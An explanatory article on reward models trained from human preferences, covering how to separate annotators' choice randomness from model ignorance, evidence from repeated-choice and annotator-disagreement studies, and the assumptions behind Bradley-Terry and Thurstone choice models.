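# Separating human choice randomness from model ignorance in reward models

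## Why a reward model's 50% can mean two things

A reward model scores an AI system's responses to prompts. Developers train it on human judgements of which responses are better, then use its scores to train language models. The scores of two responses also predict how often people would prefer the first to the second. A prediction near 50% can mean that people split evenly over the pair, or that they lean heavily one way but the training data don't show which. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic.

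### From comparisons to a trained language model

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022. Lambert (2025) describes its three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first take a language model that can only continue text and fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good answers. Next, annotators read prompts with two responses each and pick the better one, and developers fit the reward model to these picks. In the last step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

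The reward model is usually a language model itself, with a different last layer. Where the original network would output probabilities for the next word, the new layer turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. Write $r(x,y)$ for this number, the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The final training step then looks for a language model $\pi$ that maximises

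$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term, a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises that drift. Developers include this penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and optimising hard against an approximation tends to produce responses that score well without being good. A lighter use of the same scores is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest reward.

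As of late 2026, RLHF is one of several training stages. Labs also train models on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Reward models built on human preferences still matter for tone, style and many other qualities that a program can't check.

### Turning scores into probabilities

Annotators name a winner and never supply a target score, so training needs a rule that converts two scores into a prediction about the winner. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model (it follows from one particular theory of how people choose at random):

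$$p \;=\; \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $p$ is the preference probability, the chance that an annotator drawn from the labelling population picks the first response. The reward margin is the difference between the two rewards. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73, and a margin of 2.2 gives 0.90. The prediction depends only on the margin, so adding 5 to both rewards does not change it.

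Training minimises the cross-entropy loss. For a comparison in which the annotator chose $y^+$ over $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),$$

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner. A model that gave the winner 0.9 pays 0.11, a model that gave it 0.5 pays 0.69, and a model that gave it 0.1 pays 2.30. Now suppose that 70 of 100 annotators choose the first response. The average loss over their labels is lowest when the prediction is exactly 0.70. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states the general fact: minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the observed distribution of human labels and the predicted one. This is what entitles anyone to read the output as a probability at all.

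Suppose the true preference probability is either 0.9 or 0.1 and the evidence does not favour one over the other. Outputting 0.9 gives an expected loss of 1.20, while outputting 0.5 gives 0.69, the lowest possible. The expected loss depends only on the average of the candidate probabilities, so training pushes the output to 0.5, as it would if annotators were known to split evenly. The output alone therefore does not show whether annotators are split or the model lacks evidence about their preference.

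### Two cases with the same prediction

Two invented cases make this concrete.

In case A, the preference probability is known to be 0.5. For example, the two responses might be birthday poems, one funny and one tender, and a lot of earlier data shows that annotators split evenly over such pairs.

In case B, the preference probability is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance, and the model cannot distinguish between the two values. For example, one of two explanations of an obscure tax rule may be wrong. Nine in ten annotators would spot the error and pick the other explanation, but nothing in the training data indicates which one has the error.

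All of the uncertainty in case A is choice randomness, the variation in labels that would remain even if we knew the preference probability exactly. Case B has some choice randomness too, since one annotator in ten disagrees with the majority. But most of its uncertainty is model ignorance, which is uncertainty about the preference probability itself. More data or a better model could reduce this part.

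Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate this old statistical problem with a coin in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Someone who is certain that the coin is fair predicts heads with probability 1/2. So does someone who considers every possible bias equally likely, because averaging over the biases also gives 1/2. They also give an example of the second kind of uncertainty, which comes from ignorance: whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili might give each answer a 50% chance. A dictionary would resolve that uncertainty, whereas knowing that a coin is fair still leaves its next toss uncertain.

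### Splitting the total

We can separate the two parts by giving $p$ its own probability distribution. Let $Y$ be the next label, 1 if the annotator picks the first response and 0 otherwise. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) derived two ways to split the uncertainty about an output such as $Y$. They did this for Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of fixed values. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, applies both to preference labels.

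The first uses the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) \;=\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid p]\big)}_{\text{model ignorance}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid p)\big]}_{\text{choice randomness}}.$$

Given $p$, a label that is either 0 or 1 has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$, so the formula reduces to $\mathrm{Var}(p)+\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$. In case A, $p$ does not vary, so the first term is 0 and the second is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. In case B, $p$ is always 0.4 from its mean of 0.5, so the first term is $0.4^2=0.16$, and the second is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ whichever candidate is true.

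The second decomposition uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability on which a fair coin toss scores 1 bit and a certain outcome scores 0:

$$H(Y) \;=\; \underbrace{I(Y;p)}_{\text{model ignorance}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(Y\mid p)\big]}_{\text{choice randomness}}.$$

The term $I(Y;p)$ is the mutual information between the label and the preference probability, which measures how much learning $p$ would reduce uncertainty about the label on average. A label with a 90% or 10% chance has an entropy of 0.47 bits. In case B, learning $p$ would therefore reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, and the difference of 0.53 bits is the model's ignorance.

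| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Model ignorance (variance) | 0 | 0.16 |
| Choice randomness (variance) | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Model ignorance (entropy) | 0 | 0.53 bits |
| Choice randomness (entropy) | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |

The total uncertainty must be the same in both cases because, with a yes/no label, the average prediction $m$ determines both the total variance, $m(1-m)$, and the total entropy. A single predicted probability, or any score computed from it, therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, and the distribution over $p$ is needed.

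The two measures also give different proportions. In case B, ignorance makes up 64% of the total by variance and 53% by entropy, so a percentage means little unless the measure is stated. Neither measure quite captures "knowing nothing". When every bias of the coin is equally likely, the ignorance term is only 0.083 by variance and 0.28 bits by entropy, well below case B, even though case B narrows $p$ down to two values. Hüllermeier and Waegeman criticize variance as a measure of ignorance for this reason. Both terms measure how much the prediction would change if $p$ were known, and in case B it would change a lot.

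### What hangs on the difference

Suppose the developers collect one more label in case B, and the new annotator picks the first response. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $p$ is 0.9 rises from 50% to 90%, and the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.82. The ignorance term falls from 0.16 to about 0.06, while the randomness term stays at 0.09. If the annotator had picked the second response, the prediction would have fallen to 0.18, and the ignorance term would have shrunk by the same amount. In case A, the label changes nothing because $p$ is already known. A real reward model's estimate of $p$ is never exact, so in a real version of case A the label would reduce the ignorance term very slightly.

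Depeweg and colleagues showed that mutual information also equals the expected drop in uncertainty about the model's parameters from observing one label at that input. In case B, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which candidate is true before the label and 0.47 bits after it. The drop is 0.53 bits, the same amount that the entropy decomposition assigned to ignorance. Methods for choosing what to label next often rank comparisons by mutual information because it measures this expected drop.

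The difference also shows up when a system acts on the prediction many times over. Suppose it gives the first response to $n$ people from the labelling population, and each of them judges it against the second. The variance of the share who prefer it is $0.25/n$ in case A and $0.16+0.09/n$ in case B. With one person the two are equal. With 1,000 people, case A gives a share very close to one half, while case B gives a share near 90% or near 10%. Randomness averages out and ignorance does not. For a language model that will repeat whatever habits its training rewarded, to a great many users, the second kind of error is much the worse one to have. (The same arithmetic is the reason that repeated labels on one comparison can tell the cases apart.)

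The distinction between human randomness and model ignorance matters when a system can decline to choose, wait or gather information, and a reward model's developers can nearly always at least gather information. A system that must pick a response immediately has no use for the distinction, because both cases give even odds. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept this for forced choices and note that Bayesians often make this argument.

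In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wanted reward models to include uncertainty estimates. These would help identify situations where human feedback would be most informative, and let an AI agent defer to a human or act cautiously when uncertainty was large. They pointed to Bayesian methods that separate irreducible uncertainty from epistemic uncertainty, but warned that existing techniques were not good enough for inputs unlike the training data. Eight years later, according to *RewardUQ*, most reward models still output a single number per response.

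### How far "reducible" goes

Case B shows that more data doesn't always remove epistemic uncertainty, although textbooks commonly define it as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with the same numbers. A hidden fact decides whether labels at one input are 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1. All the training data come from a different input, where labels are fair coin flips regardless of the hidden fact. The ignorance at the first input therefore stays at 0.53 bits (0.368 nats, the unit Young uses) however many training examples there are. Ten labels from the first input would reduce it to at most 0.006 nats on average.

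Any number of comparisons between recipes may leave the model exactly as ignorant about the tax rule as before. Young's example is extreme, since real training data usually bear at least slightly on a new question. Young shows that any overlap eventually reduces the ignorance, but this can take a long time. If one training example in 10,000 falls on the relevant input, at least a quarter of the ignorance remains through about the first 7,800 examples. So describing model ignorance as uncertainty that more data could reduce is safe only if those data include some relevant to the question.

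In case B the split is exact because the example stipulates the two candidates and their odds. A real reward model has to estimate its distribution over $p$, and the decomposition is only as accurate as that distribution. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) points out that the mutual-information score is itself an estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove in the long run, and that its error can be large. The paper proposes dropping the two-way division altogether because researchers have given it too many meanings. This seems too strong for reward models, since the preference probability gives the division a definite meaning, provided one specifies whose preferences it describes and what information the model has.

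That proviso matters because the boundary between choice randomness and model ignorance depends on the information available. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show how adding a feature to the data can separate two classes that had seemed to overlap at random. In the example of the two poems, half the annotators might always prefer funny poems and the other half always prefer tender ones. For an annotator drawn from the whole population, the preference probability is then 0.5, and all the uncertainty is choice randomness. If the model is given a record of each annotator's taste, the randomness vanishes because every choice is predictable. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) defines epistemic uncertainty in these terms, as whatever the available experiments can reduce. An even split could also come from annotators who each waver between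 the poems, in which case a record of taste wouldn't help. Data with only one label per comparison, and no note of who gave it, would look the same in both cases.

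## Finding out why labels vary

Annotators may split evenly between two responses because individuals waver, because their tastes differ, because they read the prompt differently, or because some of them made mistakes. To tell these causes apart, a developer has to know who gave each label and ask at least some people the same question twice. Few preference datasets allow this. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that in the most widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output again.

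### What counts as choice randomness

If a reward model is given only the prompt and the two responses, all of this variation is choice randomness, including mistakes. An annotator might pick the first response by misclicking, so misclicks count towards the preference probability like any other label. Not wanting a reward model to reproduce misclicks is a reason to want cleaner labels, but it doesn't make the misclicks more predictable.

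If the model's input also includes the annotator's identity, the quantity to predict becomes $p_i$, the chance that annotator $i$ picks the first response on a given occasion. The old preference probability $p$ is the average of $p_i$ over the population. If tastes are fixed, as they might be with the two poems, every $p_i$ is 1 or 0 and no choice randomness is left. The model should still predict the population average for an annotator it has never seen, but the uncertainty is now model ignorance, which a few of that person's labels on similar comparisons could reduce.

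Missing context can also make labels look random. In one prompt from the HelpSteer2 dataset, the user asks the AI to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a kind of database). One response describes the server's advantages, and the other prints only a command line, ready for input. Which is better depends on what the user wanted, and a model given that information could predict many of the labels that now look random.

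When a person labels the same pair again, they will often not repeat a careless mistake, such as a misclick or a skimmed paragraph, but they will repeat one caused by a misunderstanding. For example, an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will apply that reading each time.

| Source of variation | Same person, asked again | Another person | Record that would help predict it |
|---|---|---|---|
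| Wavering | Often differs | Often differs | Order of the responses, time of day, what the person read before |
| Different tastes | Agrees | Often differs | Annotator identity and past labels |
| Ambiguous prompt | Agrees if the person reads it the same way | Often differs | What the user meant |
| Slips | Sometimes differs | Sometimes differs | Perhaps the time spent on the label |
| Steady misunderstanding | Agrees | Often differs | How the annotator understood the instructions |

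Real datasets lack most of the information in the last column. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), researchers who analyse these datasets typically have the prompt, the responses and the label. They sometimes have annotator IDs, but usually have no direct measure of the annotator's state or of what the annotator had seen earlier.

### Asking the same person or a different one

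Suppose response A gets 60% of the vote. This could mean that every annotator chooses A 60% of the time, or that 60% of annotators always choose A. Two labels from different people agree with probability $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$ in both cases, so adding annotators who each label the pair once can't distinguish the two cases. Repeat labels from the same person can, because they agree 52% of the time in the first case and 100% in the second.

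Real annotators presumably fall somewhere in between, and the two agreement rates show where. The law of total variance, which split uncertainty about a label into randomness and ignorance, also splits the randomness into a part within people and a part between them:

$$p(1-p) \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}_{\text{within people}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{between people}}.$$

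Two labels from different people disagree with probability $D_{\text{diff}}=2p(1-p)$. Two labels from one person disagree with probability $D_{\text{same}}=2\,\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$, provided that the second answer does not depend on the first. So

$$\text{within people}=\tfrac12 D_{\text{same}}, \qquad \text{between people}=\tfrac12\big(D_{\text{diff}}-D_{\text{same}}\big).$$

For example, suppose 62.5% of annotators choose A nine times in ten and the other 37.5% choose it one time in ten. A again gets 60% of the vote, and two different people again disagree 48% of the time. But the same person disagrees with their earlier label only 18% of the time, so the part within people is 0.09 and the part between them is 0.15. The formulas also hold for averages over a set of comparisons.

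A variance can't be negative, so $D_{\text{same}}$ can't exceed $D_{\text{diff}}$. A dataset in which each annotator labels a pair once therefore gives an upper limit on wavering and slips, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to that limit.

### How often annotators disagree, and about what

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets for which they could obtain every annotator's label. MultiPref has about 10,000 response pairs, each labelled by four people out of a pool of 189. They said which response they preferred, and whether it was slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs and roughly 1,000 annotators, with three to five people per pair. These annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues took the difference between the scores as the preference. (The original release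 of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement, which would have defeated the purpose.)

They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone had chosen a tie or only a slight preference. In MultiPref 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2 24% did. They also measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was low for both datasets, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

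A rate of 39% can include many pairs on which opinion is far from evenly split. If nine in ten annotators preferred the same response on every pair, and nobody called a tie, four annotators would still fail to be unanimous 34% of the time, and three annotators 27% of the time. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, and this stricter count is a better estimate of how many pairs divide people.

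The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the frequencies add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
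| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and errors | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues, who also trained reward models to predict this kind of disagreement, conclude that most of it reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error. They report that factors such as complexity, verbosity or underspecified prompts influence over 75% of disagreements. The errors in the last row of the table are errors in the AI's responses. Annotators may have missed them, or noticed them and disagreed about how much they mattered.

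This is good evidence against treating every dissenting label as a mistake, but weaker evidence that the dissenters have stable tastes. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text of the responses, and they agreed only moderately (an unweighted kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Two responses nearly always differ in length, so a reader looking for a cause can often pick length. More importantly, the labels on a pair all come from different people. When two annotators disagree about a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a question about gold and silver necklaces, perhaps one likes detail and the other doesn't, or perhaps neither cares much and both would answer differently next week.

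A related task provides some evidence for stable differences between people. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), participants rated emotional scenarios. Each person's departures from the consensus in one half of the data correlated at 0.66 with their departures in the other half, compared with roughly zero when identities were shuffled. People clearly differ in lasting ways on this task, though some of this may come from habits such as often using the top of the scale.

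### Repeated choices between gambles

Since the 1940s, economists and psychologists have run experiments that ask the same person the same question repeatedly, mostly about gambles for small amounts of money. Mosteller and Nogee (1951) did this in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* because they needed to find bets that a person was indifferent to, and indifference is hard to observe. According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, Mosteller and Nogee repeatedly offered ten Harvard students and five National Guardsmen the same bets on poker dice, and counted a person as indifferent to a bet if they accepted it half the time. This worked for 14 of the 15 participants, but one student chose so erratically that no utility curve would fit.

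*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) gives a fuller record. Eight Harvard students chose between the two gambles in each of ten pairs, four times a week for five weeks. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make earlier choices harder to remember, and afterwards the students weren't sure whether any pair had come up twice. In 78 of the 80 combinations of student and pair, the student chose each gamble at least once over the 20 repeats.

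Tversky was looking for intransitive preferences, in which someone prefers a to b and b to c but c to a. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, disputes that his data show any, but the choice proportions are still enough to compute both disagreement rates. Two repeats by the same student disagreed 41% of the time on average, and two choices by different students disagreed 45% of the time. By the formulas above, about 90% of the variation was within people. This is probably close to an extreme case, because Tversky built the gambles to be hard to tell apart and picked the eight students from a group of 18 because they had shown similar patterns of choice.

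People switch their answers far less on easier questions. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) gave 80 students ten choices between lotteries, each repeated three times in identical form and spread out among the other questions. On each of the four hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better, between 39% and 51% of the students switched at least once, compared with at most 6% on each of the other six. Overall, 90% of the students switched on at least one question. Differences in expected value or utility explained little of the switching once Agranov and Ortoleva controlled for question type, so the hard questions were not hard just because the lotteries had similar expected values.

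Later in the experiment they told the students that each question would come up three times in a row, and 71% still switched. Preferences are unlikely to change within a few seconds, and most of those who switched said in a questionnaire afterwards they had done it on purpose, typically to hedge. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) write in their review *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* that a desire to randomize is a cause in addition to varying preferences and mistakes. How much it contributes is still disputed. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) replicated the switching in *Beyond Noise* and found that neither task difficulty nor cognitive load could explain it. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney ran an experiment to separate the explanations and attributed most mixing between options to ordinary stochastic choice and only a small part to a taste for mixtures.

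Deliberate randomizing probably matters less when annotators compare two AI responses than when people choose between lotteries, because annotators have no gamble to hedge. Repeated comparisons are best kept far apart and unannounced.

Asking people the same question again can also change their answers. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) had 308 people make the same 15 decisions about lotteries five times without feedback. By the last round, 57.5% made choices that fit a single consistent ranking of the lotteries, nearly twice as many as in the first. So a second label isn't quite a fresh draw from the same distribution as the first.

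### Repeated labels on AI responses

There is much less evidence for language-model data. The most direct measurement comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like responses that draw on an assistant's memory of them. Participants compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. Ten of them came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% (34 of 46) when they had first called that response much better, and 59% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better.

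Someone who picks one of two responses 80% of the time would agree with their earlier choice 68% of the time, so this is a lot of inconsistency. The inconsistency is more striking because the researchers had selected pairs in which the responses differed substantially. However, the sample is very small. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 79% even if the 75 judgements were independent, which they are not, because they came from only ten people. Answering "about the same" on the second occasion also counted as disagreement, which makes people look somewhat less consistent than they would in a forced choice.

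The memory study's 68% same-person agreement can't be compared with other papers' rates of agreement between different people, because the response pairs differ. *DMoERM* (2024) puts different-person agreement at 60–75% for several early preference datasets, and the annotators in *TaP* (2025) reached nearly 80% on 300 response pairs. Comparing these rates with the 68% would suggest that people agree with strangers about as often as with themselves, which would leave almost no room for differences in taste. But same-person agreement can't be lower than different-person agreement on the same comparisons, so the gap between 68% and 80% mostly indicates that some comparisons are harder than others. The memory study can't provide a different-person rate either, since each participant judged responses based on their own memories.

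Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people give scores out of 100 instead of choosing between responses. In PRISM they found 683 cases where one annotator scored two nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them, about 20%. In 44 of these, the prompt, response and model were exactly the same, and the scores were 35 points apart on average. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

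They sorted the 44 cases by probable cause. They judged that 25 were non-attitudes, in which the annotator has no real preference but has to answer anyway, and that 14 were preferences constructed on the spot, which depend on whatever seems relevant at the time. Four more came from confusion about the task, and one was a genuine but unsettled opinion. The sorting is a reasonable guess about causes that weren't observed, and it relies heavily on content. For example, an inconsistent score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have an attitude about. For a reward model that must predict labels, all 44 cases are choice randomness. But the cause matters when developers decide what to do with the labels, because a non-attitude contains no information about what people value.

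Filtering out inconsistent annotators removes noise, but it also changes who is doing the labelling, and with it the preference probability that the reward model is supposed to learn. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency across similar prompts, not exact repeats, so some of it may be sensitivity to real differences in wording.

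### A labelling design that measures both parts

MultiPref collected four labels per pair of responses, each from a different person. For a random 500 of its 10,000 pairs, the four labels could instead come from two people who each label the pair twice. This would take no more labels, and it would measure how often people disagree with themselves and with each other on the same pairs. Each pair would give two comparisons between labels from the same person and four between labels from different people.

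The details matter because they can distort the same-person rate:

- The two occasions should be days apart, with other comparisons in between. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* left three days, and *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) had annotators relabel 10% of their examples after a week. Anyone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will look more consistent than they are.
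- Annotators shouldn't know which comparisons are repeats, or see their old answers.
- The software should randomize which response appears first on every occasion, and store the order. Otherwise someone who always favours the left-hand response will seem to have a stable preference.
- For the different-person rate, it is best to compare one person's first label with the other person's second. Practice then affects both rates in the same way.
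- Each label needs an annotator ID, a session and a time.

Suppose the same person disagrees with their earlier label on 20% of comparisons, and different people disagree on 30%. The label variance is then 0.10 within people and 0.05 between them, so annotator identity could explain at most a third of the total. With 500 comparisons, the gap between the two disagreement rates would have a standard error of about three percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a ten-point gap from zero.

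Repeating a comparison within a session, as well as between sessions, can help separate slips from changes of mind. Birnbaum (2021) did this with gambles in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, showing each choice twice in each of 30 sessions. The analysis used a true-and-error model, which assumes that a person's real preference stays fixed during a session, so any disagreement within it comes from error. If people err with probability $e$, two answers in one session disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, so a disagreement rate of 18% implies an error rate of 10%. If the rate between sessions is 26%, the extra 8 points imply that the real preference changed in about one case in eight. But people are more likely to remember a pair of essays than a pair of gambles, so for AI responses the same-session disagreement rate will probably understate the errors.

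Repeats won't reveal an ambiguous prompt or a steady misunderstanding, because both can produce consistent labels. To test for ambiguity, developers could show the same responses to a new group of annotators, spell out the user's intention, and measure how much disagreement between annotators falls. To test for misunderstanding, they could vary the instructions. *DMoERM* describes one such experiment, in which annotators who first scored five separate qualities of a piece of writing agreed more often about which piece was better overall. Higher agreement doesn't prove that the new labels are closer to what people want, because the instructions may just have imposed one standard on everyone. If the question has a checkable answer, as with the tax rule, an expert can settle it.

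Four labels per pair are only enough to estimate averages over the whole set. A developer needs many more labels on a particular pair of poems to find out whether people disagree about it or are each undecided. The extreme cases are easy to tell apart, though. If every annotator picked the funny poem 60% of the time, the chance that ten annotators would all repeat their first answers when asked again is about 1 in 700.

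## Choosing a model of random choice

A reward model can predict 50% because choices are evenly split, because evidence is lacking, or because the formula that turns rewards into probabilities can't represent how annotators choose. In that last case, more data won't correct the prediction. The usual formula, Bradley-Terry, belongs to a large family of random utility models, in which each option's utility is partly random and the chooser picks the option with the highest utility at that moment.

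### Where the logistic curve comes from

Suppose that an annotator's utility for response $i$ at the moment of choosing is $u_i=r_i+\epsilon_i$, where $r_i$ is the reward and $\epsilon_i$ is a random error. Let $\Delta=r_1-r_2$ be the reward margin. The annotator picks the first response if $u_1>u_2$, which is equivalent to $\epsilon_2<\Delta+\epsilon_1$.

Now assume that the two errors are independent and that both follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The chance that such an error falls below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$, and its density at $t$ is $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$. If $\epsilon_1$ equals $t$, the first response wins with probability $\exp(-e^{-(t+\Delta)})$. Averaging over $t$ gives

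$$p=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp\!\big(-e^{-\Delta}e^{-t}\big)\,e^{-t}\exp\!\big(-e^{-t}\big)\,dt .$$

The substitution $s=e^{-t}$ turns this into an easy integral:

$$p=\int_0^\infty \exp\!\big(-(1+e^{-\Delta})\,s\big)\,ds=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}=\sigma(\Delta).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the errors have a noise scale $\eta$, the probability becomes $\sigma(\Delta/\eta)$. Doubling both $\eta$ and all the rewards leaves the probability unchanged, so developers set $\eta=1$, which makes the noise scale the unit of reward. The Gumbel assumption has little psychological basis. Feng, Li and Wang (2015), in *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models*, attribute the formula's popularity to its closed form.

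The psychologist Louis Thurstone had used Gaussian errors in 1927. If each error has standard deviation $s$ and the two are independent, their difference is Gaussian with standard deviation $s\sqrt2$, so

$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Statisticians call this a probit model. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, writes both models as $p=F(\Delta)$, with a logistic curve for $F$ in one and a normal curve in the other.

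In Cattelan's running example, 303 economics students in Vienna compared six universities, two at a time, as places to spend a semester abroad. With Stockholm's value fixed at 0, the fitted Thurstone model puts London at 0.982 and Paris at 0.561, so the predicted share preferring London to Paris is $\Phi(0.421)=0.66$. The actual share was also 66%, counting "no preference" as half a vote. With only five fitted values, the model matches the vote shares on all 15 pairs to within 3.5 percentage points.

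The students presumably wanted different things from a semester abroad, yet their vote shares look like the product of one noisy scale.

### What Bradley-Terry assumes

The derivation used several assumptions that real annotators may not satisfy:

- All annotators share one reward scale. If half of them like long answers and half like short ones, no single reward describes either half.
- The noise scale is the same for every response and every annotator. A baffling technical answer gets no more random error than a plain one. (Letting the noise scale vary raises problems of its own, because comparisons alone may not pin it down.)
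- Errors are independent, both between the two responses and from one comparison to the next.
- Choices grow noisier only as the rewards approach each other. The margin alone sets the probability, so two pairs with the same margin must get the same prediction, however different they are.

The independence assumption fails for responses that share most of their text. If an essay and a copy with one added typo are compared, anything that makes an annotator like the essay more that day raises their rating of both versions equally, so the errors nearly cancel. If the errors are Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ and correlation $\rho$, their difference has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. With $s=1$ and a typo that lowers the reward by 0.2, independent errors imply that 56% of annotators prefer the clean version. A correlation of 0.99 raises that to 92%. Bradley-Terry can match the 92%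 by widening the reward margin between the two versions to 2.4, but then the clean essay's log-odds of beating any other essay must also be about 2.4 higher than the flawed copy's.

### A test with three responses

With only two responses to a prompt, Bradley-Terry can match any preference probability strictly between 0 and 1, because some margin produces it. A third response makes the model testable. The odds of preferring A to B are

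$$\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}}=e^{\,r_A-r_B}.$$

The margin between A and C is the sum of the margins from A to B and from B to C, so the odds multiply:

$$\frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}}=\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}}\cdot\frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}}.$$

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. The odds are 2.33 for each preference. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of preferring A to C are the product of these, 5.44, so the model predicts that 84.5% of annotators prefer A to C. If the observed share were different, that would suggest another model fits better.

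| Share preferring A to C | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 84.5% | Bradley-Terry fits exactly |
| 85.3% | Thurstone's model with independent errors fits exactly |
| Below 70% | No model with one reward per response and identical, independent errors fits |
| Below 50% | The majority preferences form a cycle |
| Below 40% | No random utility model fits |

A's margin over C is larger than its margin over B, so under any curve that rises with the margin, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the general condition, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then $p_{AC}$ is at least as large as both $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that $p_{AC}$ be at least 50%.

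The choice between the logistic and the normal curve hardly matters here. Even if the other two shares were known exactly, it would take about 8,000 labels on A and C to separate 84.5% from 85.3% by two standard errors. The curves differ more in relative terms at the extremes. Two steps of 90% imply 98.8% under Bradley-Terry and 99.5% under Thurstone, so the less favored option would be chosen one time in 82 under Bradley-Terry and one time in 190 under Thurstone.

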